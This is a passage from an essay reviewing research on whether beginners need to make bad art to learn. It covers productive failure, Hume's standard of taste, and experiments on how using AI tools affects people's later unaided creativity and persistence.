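Both experiments support the view that making things helps, and suggest that quantity alone isn't the reason. Neither shows whether participants were better designers a week later.

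### Failing before the lesson

Teachers usually explain a method and then set problems on it. In productive failure, students try a problem first, usually fail, and then get the lesson.

*Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) describes an experiment that Manu Kapur, who developed the method, ran with 133 pupils aged 14 and 15 at a school in Singapore. One group spent forty minutes on a problem about three football strikers. Using the number of goals each striker had scored in each of twenty years, the pupils had to invent a formula to show who was the most consistent. The usual answer is the standard deviation, which nobody had taught them.

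Kapur chose the numbers so that the obvious methods would fail. All three strikers averaged 14 goals a year, with a worst year of 9 and a best of 19, so pupils who compared averages, or best and worst years, found no difference. But anyone who looks down the columns can see that one striker's totals vary much more than another's (the standard deviations are 3.4 and 2.4). The pupils could therefore tell roughly what their formulas were missing.

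The pupils who tried the problem before the lesson came up with six solutions on average, none of them right. The teacher compared their attempts with one another and then worked through the standard formula. The other group had the lesson first, with worked examples, and tried the problem about the strikers afterwards. Both groups had the same teacher for four periods. In a test the next day, the pupils who had failed first were better at explaining why the formula looks the way it does and at adapting it to a kind of problem they had not seen. They were no better at calculating it. Kapur compared whole classes instead of assigning pupils individually, so the classes may have differed to begin with.

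Kapur and Roll also summarise a meta-analysis that Kapur published with Tanmay Sinha in 2021, covering 166 comparisons and more than 12,000 participants. Students who tackled the problem before the lesson did better on understanding and on applying ideas to new problems than those who had the lesson first, by d = 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). At that effect size, the average student in the problem-first group would outscore about 64% of the lesson-first group. The effect reached 0.58 when teachers followed Kapur's design principles closely. It was stronger from secondary school onwards than among younger children, and it did not extend to carrying out procedures. Kapur is evaluating his own method, but he and Roll acknowledge that evidence from outside science and mathematics is scarce, and they advise teachers not to use the method in every lesson.

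These experiments are good evidence that failing can help. They can't show that it is necessary, because the students who were taught first also learned the material. They also provide little evidence that failure helps on its own, since productive failure always ends with a lesson.

### Solutions, and other people's failures

Researchers who favour worked examples would teach novices before asking them to solve problems themselves. They argue that a novice searching for a solution has to keep the goal, the current state of the problem and several possible moves in mind at once, which leaves little capacity for noticing why a solution works. Someone who studies a finished solution can give it her full attention.

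*Problem-solving or Explicit Instruction* (2019) reports two randomised experiments with Year 5 primary pupils who were learning about the energy efficiency of lights. In one, with 64 pupils, those who had the lesson first did better on problems like the ones in the lesson and equally well on unfamiliar ones. In the other, with 71 pupils, the researchers made the material more complex by adding parts that pupils had to consider together, and those who had the lesson first did better on both kinds of problem. These results may differ from Kapur's partly because his method works less well with young children, and partly because of how many things learners have to consider at once.

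A portrait painter has to keep track of many things at once. If she darkens the cheek, the nose looks lighter, and if she moves the eye, the jaw looks wrong. On this account, failing at a portrait is a poor way for a beginner to learn, and she would do better to watch someone paint one and then try something simpler.

The failure does not have to be the learner's own, either. In *Preparatory effects of problem solving versus studying examples prior to instruction*, Hartmann, van Gog and Rummel (2021) had some students attempt a mathematics problem before a lesson and showed others a fellow student's entire failed attempt at it. Those who watched the failed attempt learned more from the lesson than those who tried the problem themselves. The same researchers' later comparison, *Productive versus vicarious failure* (2022), found the two approaches equally effective.

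This evidence counts heavily against the claim that people need to make bad art to learn ideas. A student of composition could plausibly learn from somebody else's dull landscapes why a horizon across the middle of a picture looks dull. But she can improve her motor control only by drawing. Her early drawings will be bad because she can't yet draw well, but that is only a side effect of the practice she needs.

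A generated image resembles a worked example only in being finished. It doesn't show a beginner the steps for making it or anyone's failed attempts, so these experiments give little reason to expect that collecting such images would teach her to draw.

### What a bad painting teaches

A beginner painting alone at home might paint an orange on a white plate and find that it looks like a flat disc. Her attempt meets several of Kapur and Roll's conditions. She could have approached it in many ways, she got some of it right, and she can judge the result by eye. She also used what she already believed, such as that shadows are grey, and now has reason to doubt it.

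In other respects her painting is unlike the football problem. Kapur had equalised the averages and the ranges, so his pupils focused on the differences that remained. Nobody has set up the orange to narrow her attention like this. Her painted orange may look flat because the shadow side is too light, the highlight is in the wrong place or the outline is equally sharp all the way round, and she may well mistakenly blame the paint. Kapur and Roll say that even people who design such tasks for a living often need two or three rounds to get one right.

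The biggest difference is that she gets no lesson afterward unless she finds one herself. In an evening class, the teacher might line up six students' oranges and ask which looks round, much as the teacher in Singapore did with the formulas. At home, she might look up a video on painting shadows and watch it with a question in mind. If she instead puts the painting in a cupboard and starts on a pear, she has failed without getting the lesson that was meant to make the failure productive. Many novelists are in the same position after a rejection, because publishers rarely explain what was wrong with a book.

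Making a lot of bad art therefore probably teaches people less than those who value struggle think. But if the beginner had generated the orange instead, she would have had no attempt to ask questions about. Showing her flat orange to a chatbot would be more useful, provided it explained the shadow correctly, because she would get the lesson that people who learn alone tend to lack. Even then, Kapur's results suggest that failing first would improve her understanding of light more than her brushwork.

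### Children who stop drawing

Most people make a lot of art as children and then give it up. *Drawing conclusions* (Klein, 2002) reports research by Richard Jolley, Emma Knox and Rachel Wainwright on how children see their own drawings. Young children tend to overrate them. Slightly older children draw better but are less satisfied, because they now want realism and can see they fall short. From about nine, children tend to stop drawing outside school, and often avoid it for the rest of their lives. They experience Glass's gap at an age when few people would think of themselves as beginning a career.

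Disappointment is a plausible reason for children to stop drawing at around nine, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. Homework, sports and friends who don't draw could also be why they stop. The researchers suggest that schools should teach the basics of realistic drawing and also help children appreciate other styles. If disappointment is the cause, both should keep more children drawing.

Young children's drawings may not be bad. In the 1990s, the American researcher Jessica Davis asked children, teenagers and adults to draw a happy, a sad and an angry picture. Two American artists rated the five-year-olds' drawings above those of children aged eight and eleven. Ratings rose again only among teenagers and adults who considered themselves artists, forming a U-shaped curve with age. Among other teenagers and adults, ratings stayed low.

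David Pariser and Axel van den Berg then gave the same tasks to members of Montreal's Chinese community. American judges' scores again formed a U, but Chinese judges put the five-year-olds last. In *Linear and U-shape Trends in the Development of Expressive Drawing*, Jolley, Barlow and colleagues review this dispute and add a study of 314 people in an English city, from four-year-olds to adults. Two artists scored the drawings. The scores rose steadily until about age twelve. After that, they kept rising among people who studied art and levelled off or fell among those who did not. The U appeared only after the researchers adjusted the scores for how realistically each person could draw.

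Whether early work is bad depends partly on who judges it. In *The U Shaped Curve in the Low Countries*, a partial replication, many judges with art training still shared the modernist preference for young children's drawings, while children and adults who were not artists did not. The English results seem to support critics of AI, because the people who kept practising appeared to keep improving. But the researchers tested different people at each age, and the art students may already have been the best at drawing when they were twelve.

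Polished AI images could lead a discouraged nine-year-old to keep drawing or to quit. Suppose she is making a comic about a horse but can't draw horses. With generated horses, she might draw the rider herself, finish the comic and start another instead of giving up. Or she might compare her own horse with one generated in ten seconds and never draw another. Children have always seen better drawings than theirs in books, so the added discouragement may be slight. But the comparison is more direct when the picture was made at her request, because it shows her own idea, done better.

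A child learning to draw a horse might find another child's attempt especially useful. Hartmann, van Gog and Rummel (2020), in *Do examples of failure effectively prepare students for learning from subsequent instruction?*, found that examples of failure helped more when students saw the person in the example as similar to themselves. However, the students were learning mathematics, and the study did not involve AI. A better test would be to give some nine-year-olds an image generator, withhold it from others, and count how many in each group still drew for pleasure at twelve.

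### Roughness as a sign of human work

If AI makes polished work easy to produce, rough work may gain value as evidence that a person made it. Brinkhof (2026), in *How AI Will Make Art Worse*, predicts that artists will make deliberately flawed, half-finished work that is more like sketches and unedited first drafts. He compares this with the nineteenth century, when painters who could no longer compete with the camera at likeness turned to subjective styles such as Impressionism. He already sees a version of this change on YouTube, where more people deliver video essays to the camera with little or no editing. He expects artists to stop wanting to be seen as masters and to try to keep the untrained spirit of their earliest work. Dean (2026), in *AI art is making digital artists embrace imperfections*, reports a similar change among digital artists.

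Beginners may not benefit much from a taste for visible flaws. An artist who leaves a drawing rough chooses which lines to leave, and a beginner can't. Anyone can also ask an image generator for shaky lines and smudged pencil, and once enough people do, a shaky line will no longer be evidence that a person made the picture. Buyers would have to know who made it and how. Brinkhof expects artists to stay ahead by constantly reinventing their style, which takes more control than most beginners have.

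A change of fashion among artists may not influence beginners. Klee, Miró, Picasso and other modern artists collected or studied young children's drawings in the twentieth century, and many people with art training still admire such work. Yet nine-year-olds kept giving up drawing because their work didn't meet their own standards.

Where the new taste takes hold, beginners could find an audience without getting any better. It might even give them a reason to stay as they are, and Brinkhof expects artists to want to. But a beginner who wants to make an orange look round will still have to learn about shadow.

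## Can taste develop without making things?

A beginner who never learns to paint an orange that looks round might still learn to see when someone else's looks flat. Saharan and colleagues would probably doubt this, since they think people develop judgment by working through the resistance of the work itself. In its strongest form, their view implies that people who generate pictures instead of making them will never learn to judge pictures, including their own. If that view is wrong, these people may lack craft but could still become good editors or art directors.

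### Hume's judge

The Scottish philosopher David Hume asked in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) how one person's taste can be better than another's if beauty exists only in the mind of whoever perceives it. He answered that some people are better qualified to judge. They have good sense and a delicate eye or ear, and they have practised, compared many works and put aside their prejudices. He held that the standard of taste is the joint verdict of such judges.

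Hume illustrates delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a barrel of wine. One calls it good apart from a hint of leather, the other apart from a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and a key on a leather thong is found at the bottom. Hume points out that their palates would have been just as good if nobody had found the key, though it would have been harder to convince anyone. A learner needs that kind of check more than they did, because without it she can't tell whether she tasted iron or imagined it.

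On Hume's account, a critic has to study a lot of painting but doesn't have to paint. He says that nothing improves taste more than "practice in a particular art" and frequent contemplation of one kind of beauty, but the practice he goes on to describe consists entirely of looking. A newcomer has only a vague feeling about a work and can at most call the whole thing beautiful or ugly. With experience, she sees the merits and faults of each part. Hume concludes that people become skilled at judging the same way they become skilled at making, through practice. This comparison treats judging and making as separate activities, each with its own practice.

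The looking has to be careful, though. Hume wants a judge to examine an important work more than once, because a first encounter is hurried and confused, and because some showy work pleases at first but soon becomes dull. The judge also needs to have compared works "admired in different ages and nations", because people naturally take the most finished work they know for the best possible. Even a crude painting has some bright colour and some likeness, which will impress a person who has seen nothing better.

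### Judges who don't make art

In *Politics*, Aristotle took nearly the opposite view. He thought it "difficult, if not impossible" for people who do not perform music to judge those who do, so children should learn to sing and play. He also recommended drawing lessons because they make people judges of the beauty of the human body. In a passage that Classical Wisdom reprints, he acknowledged that the Spartans said they could tell good melodies from bad without learning music. He still insisted that judges must have practised when young, but he gave no example of a melody the Spartans got wrong.

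Aristotle also asked for much less making than modern critics of AI do. He thought children learning music should stop well short of the skill that professional contests demand, and that adults may give up playing altogether. Most people who now generate pictures drew for years as children. If a modest amount of early practice is enough, many of them have already had some, although few had good teaching.

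Maxwell Perkins edited F. Scott Fitzgerald, Ernest Hemingway and Thomas Wolfe without publishing a novel of his own, which is enough to show that a person can judge an art without practising it. But Perkins had been a newspaper reporter, so he knew how to write prose, and an editor's work is unusually close to making. An editor reads a draft, says what is wrong with it, and later sees from the revision whether his advice helped. Authors argue with him, and reviewers and readers eventually respond to the books he chose. Similarly, a curator can hang two paintings side by side, see that one weakens the other, and move one of them. These examples show that people can develop judgment without making things, but not that they can develop it without the other experiences that usually come with making, such as testing their choices and hearing criticism.

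Many critics also know how artists make things, even if they can't do it themselves. In *Eye Movements during Art Appreciation by Students Taking a Photo Creation Course*, Ishiguro, Yokosawa and Okada (2016) contrast critics with photographers. Critics interpret a photograph mainly through art history, while photographers also draw on their own experience and may try out a technique they have spotted. Both groups imagine how the photographer made the image. Novices rarely do this, and mostly look at the people and objects in it.

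### What makers notice

According to Shottenkirk's *Aesthetics from the Visual Artists' Viewpoint* (2021), visual artists look at low-level features and treat them as things they can doubt, revise and rearrange. Where a gallery visitor sees a sad woman by a window, a painter may see a grey patch beside a warmer one and wonder whether darkening the first would improve the picture.

This habit could improve taste as well as craft. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* explains, people can't always tell which features of a work cause their feelings about it, and a good critic works this out before giving a verdict. A painter who suspects that the hard outline is making her orange look flat can soften the outline, leave everything else alone, and look again, whereas a viewer in a gallery can only imagine the change. The benefit to taste is an inference, and none of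 the experiments below isolates this effect.

Ishiguro and colleagues studied whether perception changed among 21 University of Tokyo undergraduates who took a 14-class photography course. The students learned about exposure, shutter speed and lighting, took their own pictures, and held an exhibition. They looked at the same 12 photographs before and after the course while a camera tracked their eyes. Of the 13 students with usable recordings, 11 said they now looked at photographs differently, and nine of those mentioned composition or lighting. One had previously looked at the faces in portraits and now wondered where the light came from.

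The students' eye movements changed less than their descriptions did. Their gaze rested more briefly on each point in photographs with recognisable subjects, which the researchers take as a sign of more active exploration. Their eyes also made more long jumps across portraits and landscapes in the classic style, but not across street photographs, although the course had covered all three. The study had no comparison group, and the course included discussions of famous photographs, so the students might have learned to notice lighting without taking any photographs themselves.

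*The impact of sensorimotor experience on affective evaluation of dance* (Kirsch, Drommelschmidt and Cross, 2013) cites Montero's argument that dance training lets people feel a movement as they watch it, and so notice grace, power and precision they might otherwise miss. In the paper's own experiment, 60 people with little or no dance training spent four days with two routines from a video game. One group danced them, another watched them, and a third heard only the music. Only the group that danced enjoyed watching the routines more afterwards.

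Here dancing affected enjoyment in a way that watching did not, but nobody tested whether the dancers had become better at telling a good performance from a poor one. They may even have become worse, because people who make things notice more but also have more to be partial about. Someone who has spent four days learning a hip swivel has a reason to favor it, which Hume would call a prejudice.

### What looking can teach

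Takeshi Okada and Kentaro Ishibashi came close to testing whether looking at art can teach what making it teaches. Their experiment, which Okada (2016) describes in *The role of inspiration in artistic creation*, was a sequel to their copying experiment and followed the same three-day plan. On the second day, one group copied an artist's work and another only looked at it. A third group made their own drawings after a verbal suggestion about style, and a fourth made their own drawings without one. Creativity increased about as much in people who looked for long enough as in those who copied. The verbal suggestion had no effect.

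The result concerns what people drew, so it bears on taste only indirectly. But Okada attributes it to a change in perception, in which spending a long time with an unfamiliar picture weakens beginners' belief that drawings should look realistic. Another experiment in the series supports his explanation. Copying abstract or semi-abstract work made people's later drawings more creative, while copying realistic work, which they already understood, did not. On his account, beginners need enough time with an unfamiliar picture, but they don't need to copy it.

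Explanation can also change people's opinions of art quite quickly. In *The role of art knowledge training on aesthetic judgements and executive functions*, Bara, Cross and Ramsey (2025) showed psychology students a 22-minute art-history lesson on 20 paintings by the Spanish Impressionist Joaquín Sorolla. It covered composition, colour and light as well as Sorolla's life. The students rated paintings before and after the lesson, including how much they liked them and how skilful they found them. The lesson changed their ratings of the paintings it discussed and of other Sorollas they had never seen, but not of paintings in other styles, such as Paul Gauguin's. In a second experiment, the effect extended to paintings by an artist with a style similar to Sorolla's, and it extended further when the lesson lasted more than 16 minutes.

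These students learned something they could apply to new pictures, without painting anything themselves. It is unclear whether their taste improved, because the researchers measured the students' ratings but not how accurate they were. A student whose opinion of Sorolla changes after 22 minutes with an enthusiastic guide may have learned to see the light on the water, or may have learned to agree with the guide. What the students learned was also narrow, so someone who wanted to judge painting in general would need many such lessons on many kinds of painting, much as Hume thought.

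Measuring accuracy requires a test with right answers. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *The development of visual aesthetic sensitivity in students in China*, used a test with 25 pairs of abstract designs. Each pair contains an original and a version that the test's makers altered for the worse, and people get a point for choosing the original. Among 1,340 university students, those studying art and design averaged 19.34 and the others 18.06, an effect size of about d = 0.37.

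Among first-year students, who had only begun their training, art students scored no higher than the others, averaging 18.37 against 18.67. This is some evidence against the possibility that people with good taste are more likely to study art.

| Year of study | Art and design students | Other students | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18.37 | 18.67 | −0.30 |
| Second | 19.98 | 17.27 | 2.71 |
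| Third | 20.13 | 18.51 | 1.62 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that artistic training improves aesthetic sensitivity. The table fits that conclusion, but not as well as it first appears to. Nearly half of the change between the first and second years comes from low scores among students not studying art, which an art course can't explain. The third year is better evidence because the non-art students scored about as well as in the first year, but it includes only 55 art students. The researchers also tested different people in each year, so a strong intake or the departure of weaker students could produce the same pattern.

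The test is fairly crude. Thirteen-year-olds, who took it on paper in class, averaged 19.13, nearly as high as the art students who took it online. Either these children had nearly as much taste as design students, or choosing between abstract patterns captures little of what design students learn. Even a real improvement would not show that making things was responsible, as with the painting and drawing courses that Schlegel studied.

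### Repeated exposure to bad paintings

Someone who sees a lot of bad art might learn to recognize its faults, or might just get used to it. Psychologists have good evidence for the second possibility in the mere exposure effect, a tendency to like things more after encountering them repeatedly. In 2003 James Cutting briefly showed psychology students slides of Impressionist paintings, with the lesser-known ones appearing four times as often as the famous ones. Afterwards the students preferred the lesser-known paintings more often than students who had not seen the slides.

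All of Cutting's paintings were fairly good. Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *How do you know if ‘bad’ art really is bad?*, describe an experiment that included bad ones. They used landscapes by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais and by Thomas Kinkade, an American whose work one critic had called a kitsch crime against aesthetics. More than 100 students took part, according to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*. During classes, one group saw some of the paintings once and others four or five times, while a control group saw none. Both groups then rated how much they liked each painting.

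The students liked the Kinkades less after seeing them more often. Accounts of the Millais result differ. According to the university's announcement, students liked his paintings more, while Meskin and colleagues write only that liking did not fall. Big Think reports little or no change, and adds that students had slightly preferred Kinkade to begin with. Meskin and colleagues compare Kinkade's paintings to a badly made ale, whose faults may not be obvious at the first sip.

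The result resembles Hume's prediction that showy work soon loses its appeal. It also suggests that exposure alone can move people's preferences towards those of critics, since nobody told the students what was wrong with Kinkade. But boredom could have the same effect, because the slides included 48 paintings by Kinkade and only 12 by Millais. In *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, Cutting objects that one bad artist cannot represent all bad art, and that a proper test needs at least two good and two bad painters from the same period. But he accepts that exposure may have different effects for good and bad pictures.

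Meskin and colleagues later considered using the painter Armen Eloyan as another example of bad art. After a while they began to like his paintings, so they dropped him, reasoning that they should have liked the work less if it were bad. This is a risky way to choose pictures for a follow-up, because if researchers remove every bad painting that people come to like, the remaining ones will tend to confirm that people don't come to like bad paintings over time.

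Even a clean result would have shown only that students liked the paintings more or less than before. The researchers chose not to ask how good the paintings were, because students might have confused artistic worth with technical skill. A student who has come to like Kinkade less has not necessarily learned to explain why, or to recognise the same fault in a painter whose work is new to her.

### Sorting hundreds of generated images

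Suppose a man writing a fantasy novel wants a lighthouse on the cover. Over a month he generates 400 pictures, four at a time, and picks a favourite from each set. None of the experiments above involved AI, so the conclusions about him below are inferences from their results.

He has much of what Hume asked for, since he looks at many pictures of one kind and makes 100 choices between them. The four pictures in a set come from the same request, so they differ mostly in details, such as how high the horizon is or where the light falls. Comparing them should draw his attention to these details, a little like the pairs in the Chinese study. By the end of the month he will probably notice things about lighthouses that he didn't at the start.

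The range of his comparisons is much poorer. If he looks only at one system's pictures, he may assume that the best of them is as good as a picture of a lighthouse can be. He also asked for pictures that matched an idea he already had, while Okada's students gained from pictures that didn't match theirs. And he may look at each one for only a few seconds. Takeshi Shinohara, a contemporary artist whom Okada studied, also produced more than 100 images within weeks when he responded to Marcel Duchamp's *Large Glass*, but they were drawings and photographs exploring his own ideas and that one work.

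He also lacks an explanation of his choices. Hume observed that many people who barely perceive beauty on their own can enjoy a fine stroke once someone points it out. The man could ask a chatbot why one lighthouse is better than another, and if its reasons were good, they might do for him what the lesson on Sorolla did for the students. But a person with little taste can't easily tell good reasons from ones that only sound good.

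He also has nothing like the key in the barrel. The people who made the test for the Chinese students knew which design in each pair was the original. When he rejects the second picture and keeps the third, nobody tells him that the second was better. He could make the same mistake 100 times, become more confident each time, and end up with a settled preference that feels to him like taste.

Finally, he can replace a bad choice in ten seconds, so he has little reason to think about what went wrong. A painter who picks a dull composition may spend a week on it before finding out. If he publishes the novel and it doesn't sell, he won't know whether to blame the cover, the title or the prose. Painters who work alone also lack some of these things, including explanations and an outside standard, so the gap between them and him is smaller than a comparison with art school would suggest.

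Painters can change one thing and look again. If the man rewrites his request and gets four new pictures of a lighthouse, the sky, the rocks and the brushwork may all have changed along with the light, so he can't tell which change improved the picture. With a tool that let him darken only the sky, he could test his reactions as a painter does, without knowing how to paint. If this is how making things trains taste, the harm comes from replacing whole pictures instead of revising them, regardless of who or what makes the revisions.

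A direct test would measure people's taste before and after long use of AI, and none of the studies above did so. Bara and colleagues tested the effects of a single short lesson, and Zhang and colleagues never tested the same student twice. Researchers could assign beginners to spend six months generating and sorting pictures, drawing, or studying pictures in museums, and then ask everyone to judge unfamiliar work by human artists. The museum group would be essential for telling whether drawing itself improves taste. Suppose the people who drew did better than those who generated pictures, but no better than those who only looked. The generators' problem would then be what they had looked at and how, which they could fix without learning to draw.

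## After creating with AI, how well do people create without it?

Several research teams have compared the unaided work of people who had practised with AI and people who had practised alone. They used short tasks, such as inventing uses for a shoe or rewriting a cover letter. In some experiments the people who had practised with AI did worse than those who had practised alone, in some they did about as well, and in a few they did better.

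### What AI adds while people use it

People often produce better work with AI than without it. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 studies in which 2,798 people did creative tasks with or without AI. Those who had AI did better by g = 0.27 on average (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.53). At that effect size, the average person with AI would outscore about 61% of people without it.

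The effect varies a lot between experiments. Holzner and colleagues' variance estimate implies a standard deviation of about 0.57, twice the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, AI would make people's work worse in nearly a third of such experiments. AI helped most with product ideas (g = 0.74) and hardly at all with creative writing (g = 0.05). Laypeople gained a lot (g = 0.65), while academic and business participants gained nothing on average. People who worked with AI also came up with less varied ideas (g = −0.86), though this is based on only six comparisons.

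Beginners therefore have the most reason to be impressed by their assisted work, but these figures measure only assisted performance. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised study of 117 university students. ChatGPT improved the students' essays, but those who used it showed no significant advantage in knowledge or in applying that knowledge elsewhere.

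Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) had 219 professional and student artists make two illustrations for excerpts from novels. They argue that AI may lower people's motivation and the quality of their finished work, and they link the drop in quality to a lower return on effort. If the software's first picture is passable, an artist may gain little from working on it for another hour. Stopping there could be sensible under a deadline, but a student who stops also misses an hour of practice.

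*The Impact of Generative AI Dependence on University Students' Creativity* (Yuan, Liu and Yang, August 2026) randomly assigned 132 students to high or low dependence on AI. The high-dependence group had to use ChatGPT's answers for a calculation, a summary and a translation, and were told those answers were optimal. The low-dependence group did the same tasks alone. Everyone then listed innovative uses for a tennis racket and a water pipe. Three raters, who did not know which group each list came from, scored the low-dependence group higher (d = 0.70). This result could suggest that relying on AI damages creativity.

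However, both groups used ChatGPT for the creative task. Yuan and colleagues told the high-dependence group to adopt its ideas directly, and the low-dependence group to use it for reference and finish the work themselves. (They also mention reminding students before this task that AI was banned, but the high-dependence group had ChatGPT either way.) The raters therefore compared ideas copied from ChatGPT with ideas that students had at least thought about. The experiment is good evidence that copying produces a duller list, but it can't show that anyone had become less creative, because the high-dependence group never worked without AI.

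### Ideas after the AI has gone

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2025) tested people's creativity without AI after some of them had used it. In one experiment, 460 people had two minutes each to think of creative uses for three everyday objects, such as a tyre or a table. Some worked alone, some saw seven ideas from a language model for each object, and some saw seven strategies that the model had based on a brainstorming checklist. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute, to give them time to forget, and thought of uses for a new object without help.

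In this last round, the ideas of people who had seen strategies were less original than those of people who had always worked alone. People who had seen ready-made ideas did not differ detectably from those who had always worked alone. All three groups produced about the same number of ideas.

The other experiment used word puzzles, in which people look for a word that goes with three others. For "shelf", "log" and "worm", the answer is "book". Over three rounds, 640 people worked alone, received the model's answer, or received words associated with each clue. After playing the same game of Snake, they all tried two puzzles unaided. The people who had received associated words solved 10.6 percentage points fewer than those who had worked alone (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6). Again, the people who had received answers did about as well as those who had worked alone.

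Kumar and colleagues conclude that AI may hinder independent creativity, but in their results the harm came from coaching with strategies, and finished answers did no measurable harm. Critics of AI mostly fear that it will hand people finished work, and many would prefer coaching. The strategies took longer to read, and people who saw them wrote down fewer ideas while the strategies were available, so they had less practice before the test. They may also have been more tired, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. No group got the same strategies from a book or a teacher, so the harm may have come from the advice itself and had little to do with AI.

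People who worked alone also had little chance to learn anything, so those who let an AI do the work missed little learning. Six minutes of inventing uses for a tyre is unlikely to make anyone more inventive, and people who worked on the puzzles alone never found out whether they had solved them.

In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave 61 students two tasks a day for a week. The students had three minutes to list uses for an object, and as long as they liked to solve a product problem, such as finding new functions for virtual-reality glasses. From the second day to the sixth, 31 students used ChatGPT and 30 worked without it. Everyone worked without it on the first and seventh days, and a month later they listed uses for one more object.

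On the sixth day, the students with ChatGPT scored 39.8 for novelty and the others scored 14.8. The score adds up the ratings of all of a student's ideas, so having more ideas also raises it. On the seventh day, when neither group had ChatGPT, the gap shrank to 4.6 points (17.6 against 13.0), which could be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues write that ChatGPT "boxes human creative capability in the long run". The scores in their study don't support this, because the former ChatGPT users did no worse than the control group on the seventh day or a month later. In one table, the former users scored significantly higher than the control group on the usefulness of their product solutions on the seventh day and on novelty a month later. Liu and colleagues report no difference on either measure in the text, and the novelty gap is much smaller in another table.

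The control group had done five more days of unaided work than the ChatGPT users but performed no better afterward. This is only weak evidence against the idea that AI had deprived the others of valuable practice, because with about 30 students in each group, the experiment would miss a medium effect about half the time.

The ChatGPT users' ideas did stay more alike. A month later, the average similarity between ideas was 0.39 among former users and 0.33 in the control group, on a scale where 1 means identical. The groups had been almost equal on the first day, at 0.35 and 0.36. Kumar and colleagues also found that people's ideas stayed more alike after they had seen a model's strategies, but not after they had seen its ideas. Such a change could matter more to an artist than a small drop in average ratings. For example, it is a problem for a novelist if their plots resemble everyone else's,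 even if someone who read only one of them wouldn't notice.

### Giving up sooner

Learning an art takes repeated attempts, so an AI could do harm by making people less willing to persist, even if it left their ability unchanged. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this with fractions, which are unrelated to art but have right answers.

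In one experiment with 354 recruits, some people had an AI assistant for the first 12 problems and the rest worked alone. The assistant already had each solution, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The assistant was then removed without warning, and everyone tried three more problems. People who had been given the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%. The effect size for problems solved was d = −0.45.

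This experiment probably exaggerates the harm. To leave out people who couldn't do basic fractions, the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check together removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had AI. The AI group therefore kept more people who were bad at fractions.

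Liu and colleagues noticed the problem and repeated the experiment with 667 people, of whom they analysed 585. This time they decided whom to exclude using a short test given before the AI appeared. They also gave the people without AI a sidebar of worked solutions that later vanished, in case losing something from the screen was itself distracting. The former AI users solved 71% of the final problems and the others 77% (d = −0.20). The former AI users also skipped slightly more, 10% against 7%, but that difference could be chance. In a smaller experiment with reading questions, both differences were clear. Former AI users answered 76% correctly and skipped 8%, while the others answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%.

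In the repeated fractions experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who cared least about the task may have been most likely to ask for answers.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave up. Instant answers may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that ordinary effort begins to feel excessive. People who don't work through problems on their own may also never find out what they are capable of. Both explanations could apply to drawing. For example, someone used to generating a picture of a horse in ten seconds might be unwilling to spend an hour drawing its legs.

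The participants knew that their pay did not depend on correct answers, so they could skip a problem without losing money. Someone who draws for pleasure is in a similar position, since she can stop whenever she likes. However, the participants took the test immediately after losing access to the AI, and any impatience might have worn off by the next morning.

### Practice that taught more with AI

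Lira and colleagues got the opposite result with cover letters. In one experiment, 2,238 adults rewrote a bad letter and then had a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making it easy to respond. Some then practised on another letter with an AI tool that rewrote text according to the principles, others practised alone, and the rest didn't practise. Everyone then had seven minutes to rewrite a new letter without AI and was offered a reward for doing it well.

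People who practised with AI wrote better letters than people who practised alone (d = 0.38), and their lead was about as large a day later (d = 0.41). They had practised for about 11% less time and typed roughly a quarter as much. They did not believe they had learned more than the others, so the tool had not inflated their view of their own skill.

The groups differed less in human readers' choices than in a language model's scores on the five principles. The difference in scores was d = 0.38, so a letter from someone who had practised with AI would outscore one from someone who had practised alone about 61% of the time. The readers saw pairs of letters from different groups and chose which applicant they would rather interview. They picked people who had practised with AI 54% of the time and people who had practised alone 50% of the time.

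People who used the AI did better than people who practised alone, but practising alone taught almost nothing. A day later, the solo group wrote no better than people who had skipped the exercise (d = 0.05). They had spent about four minutes on a single letter and received one suggestion for improving it, which is far less than Ericsson meant by deliberate practice.

Lira and colleagues also compared AI with help from 49 professional editors, who had an average of 25 years' experience. 2,997 people rewrote a letter alone and returned the next day to revise it. Some used the AI tool, some had an editor's comments and rewritten version, and some searched Google for examples and tips. Everyone then rewrote a new letter without help. The AI group scored higher than the group helped by editors (d = 0.20) and the Google group (d = 0.46).

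The scoring favored the AI tool, because the tool applied the same five principles the scorer looked for. An editor who saw that a letter sounded insincere could have taught its writer something useful without raising the score. Human readers chose applicants from the AI and editors' groups equally often, 51% of the time each. Matching the editors is a good result for the AI, since few beginners can get an experienced editor to rewrite their work.

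In a further experiment with 2,003 people, some participants did no writing during the practice period and only read a letter that the AI had rewritten, which they couldn't edit. On the unaided test, they beat people who had practised alone (d = 0.37) and did as well as people who had practised with the tool. The same was true a day later. Participants apparently learned from the AI's example, with no further benefit from working with the tool.

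However, these readers were well prepared to learn from an example. They had already tried to improve a bad letter and had just learned five principles to look for in the good one. A beginner who generates a portrait usually has no such principles to look for. A closer equivalent would be a student who paints an orange that looks flat, takes a lesson on shadows, and then sees an AI's corrected version of the painting.

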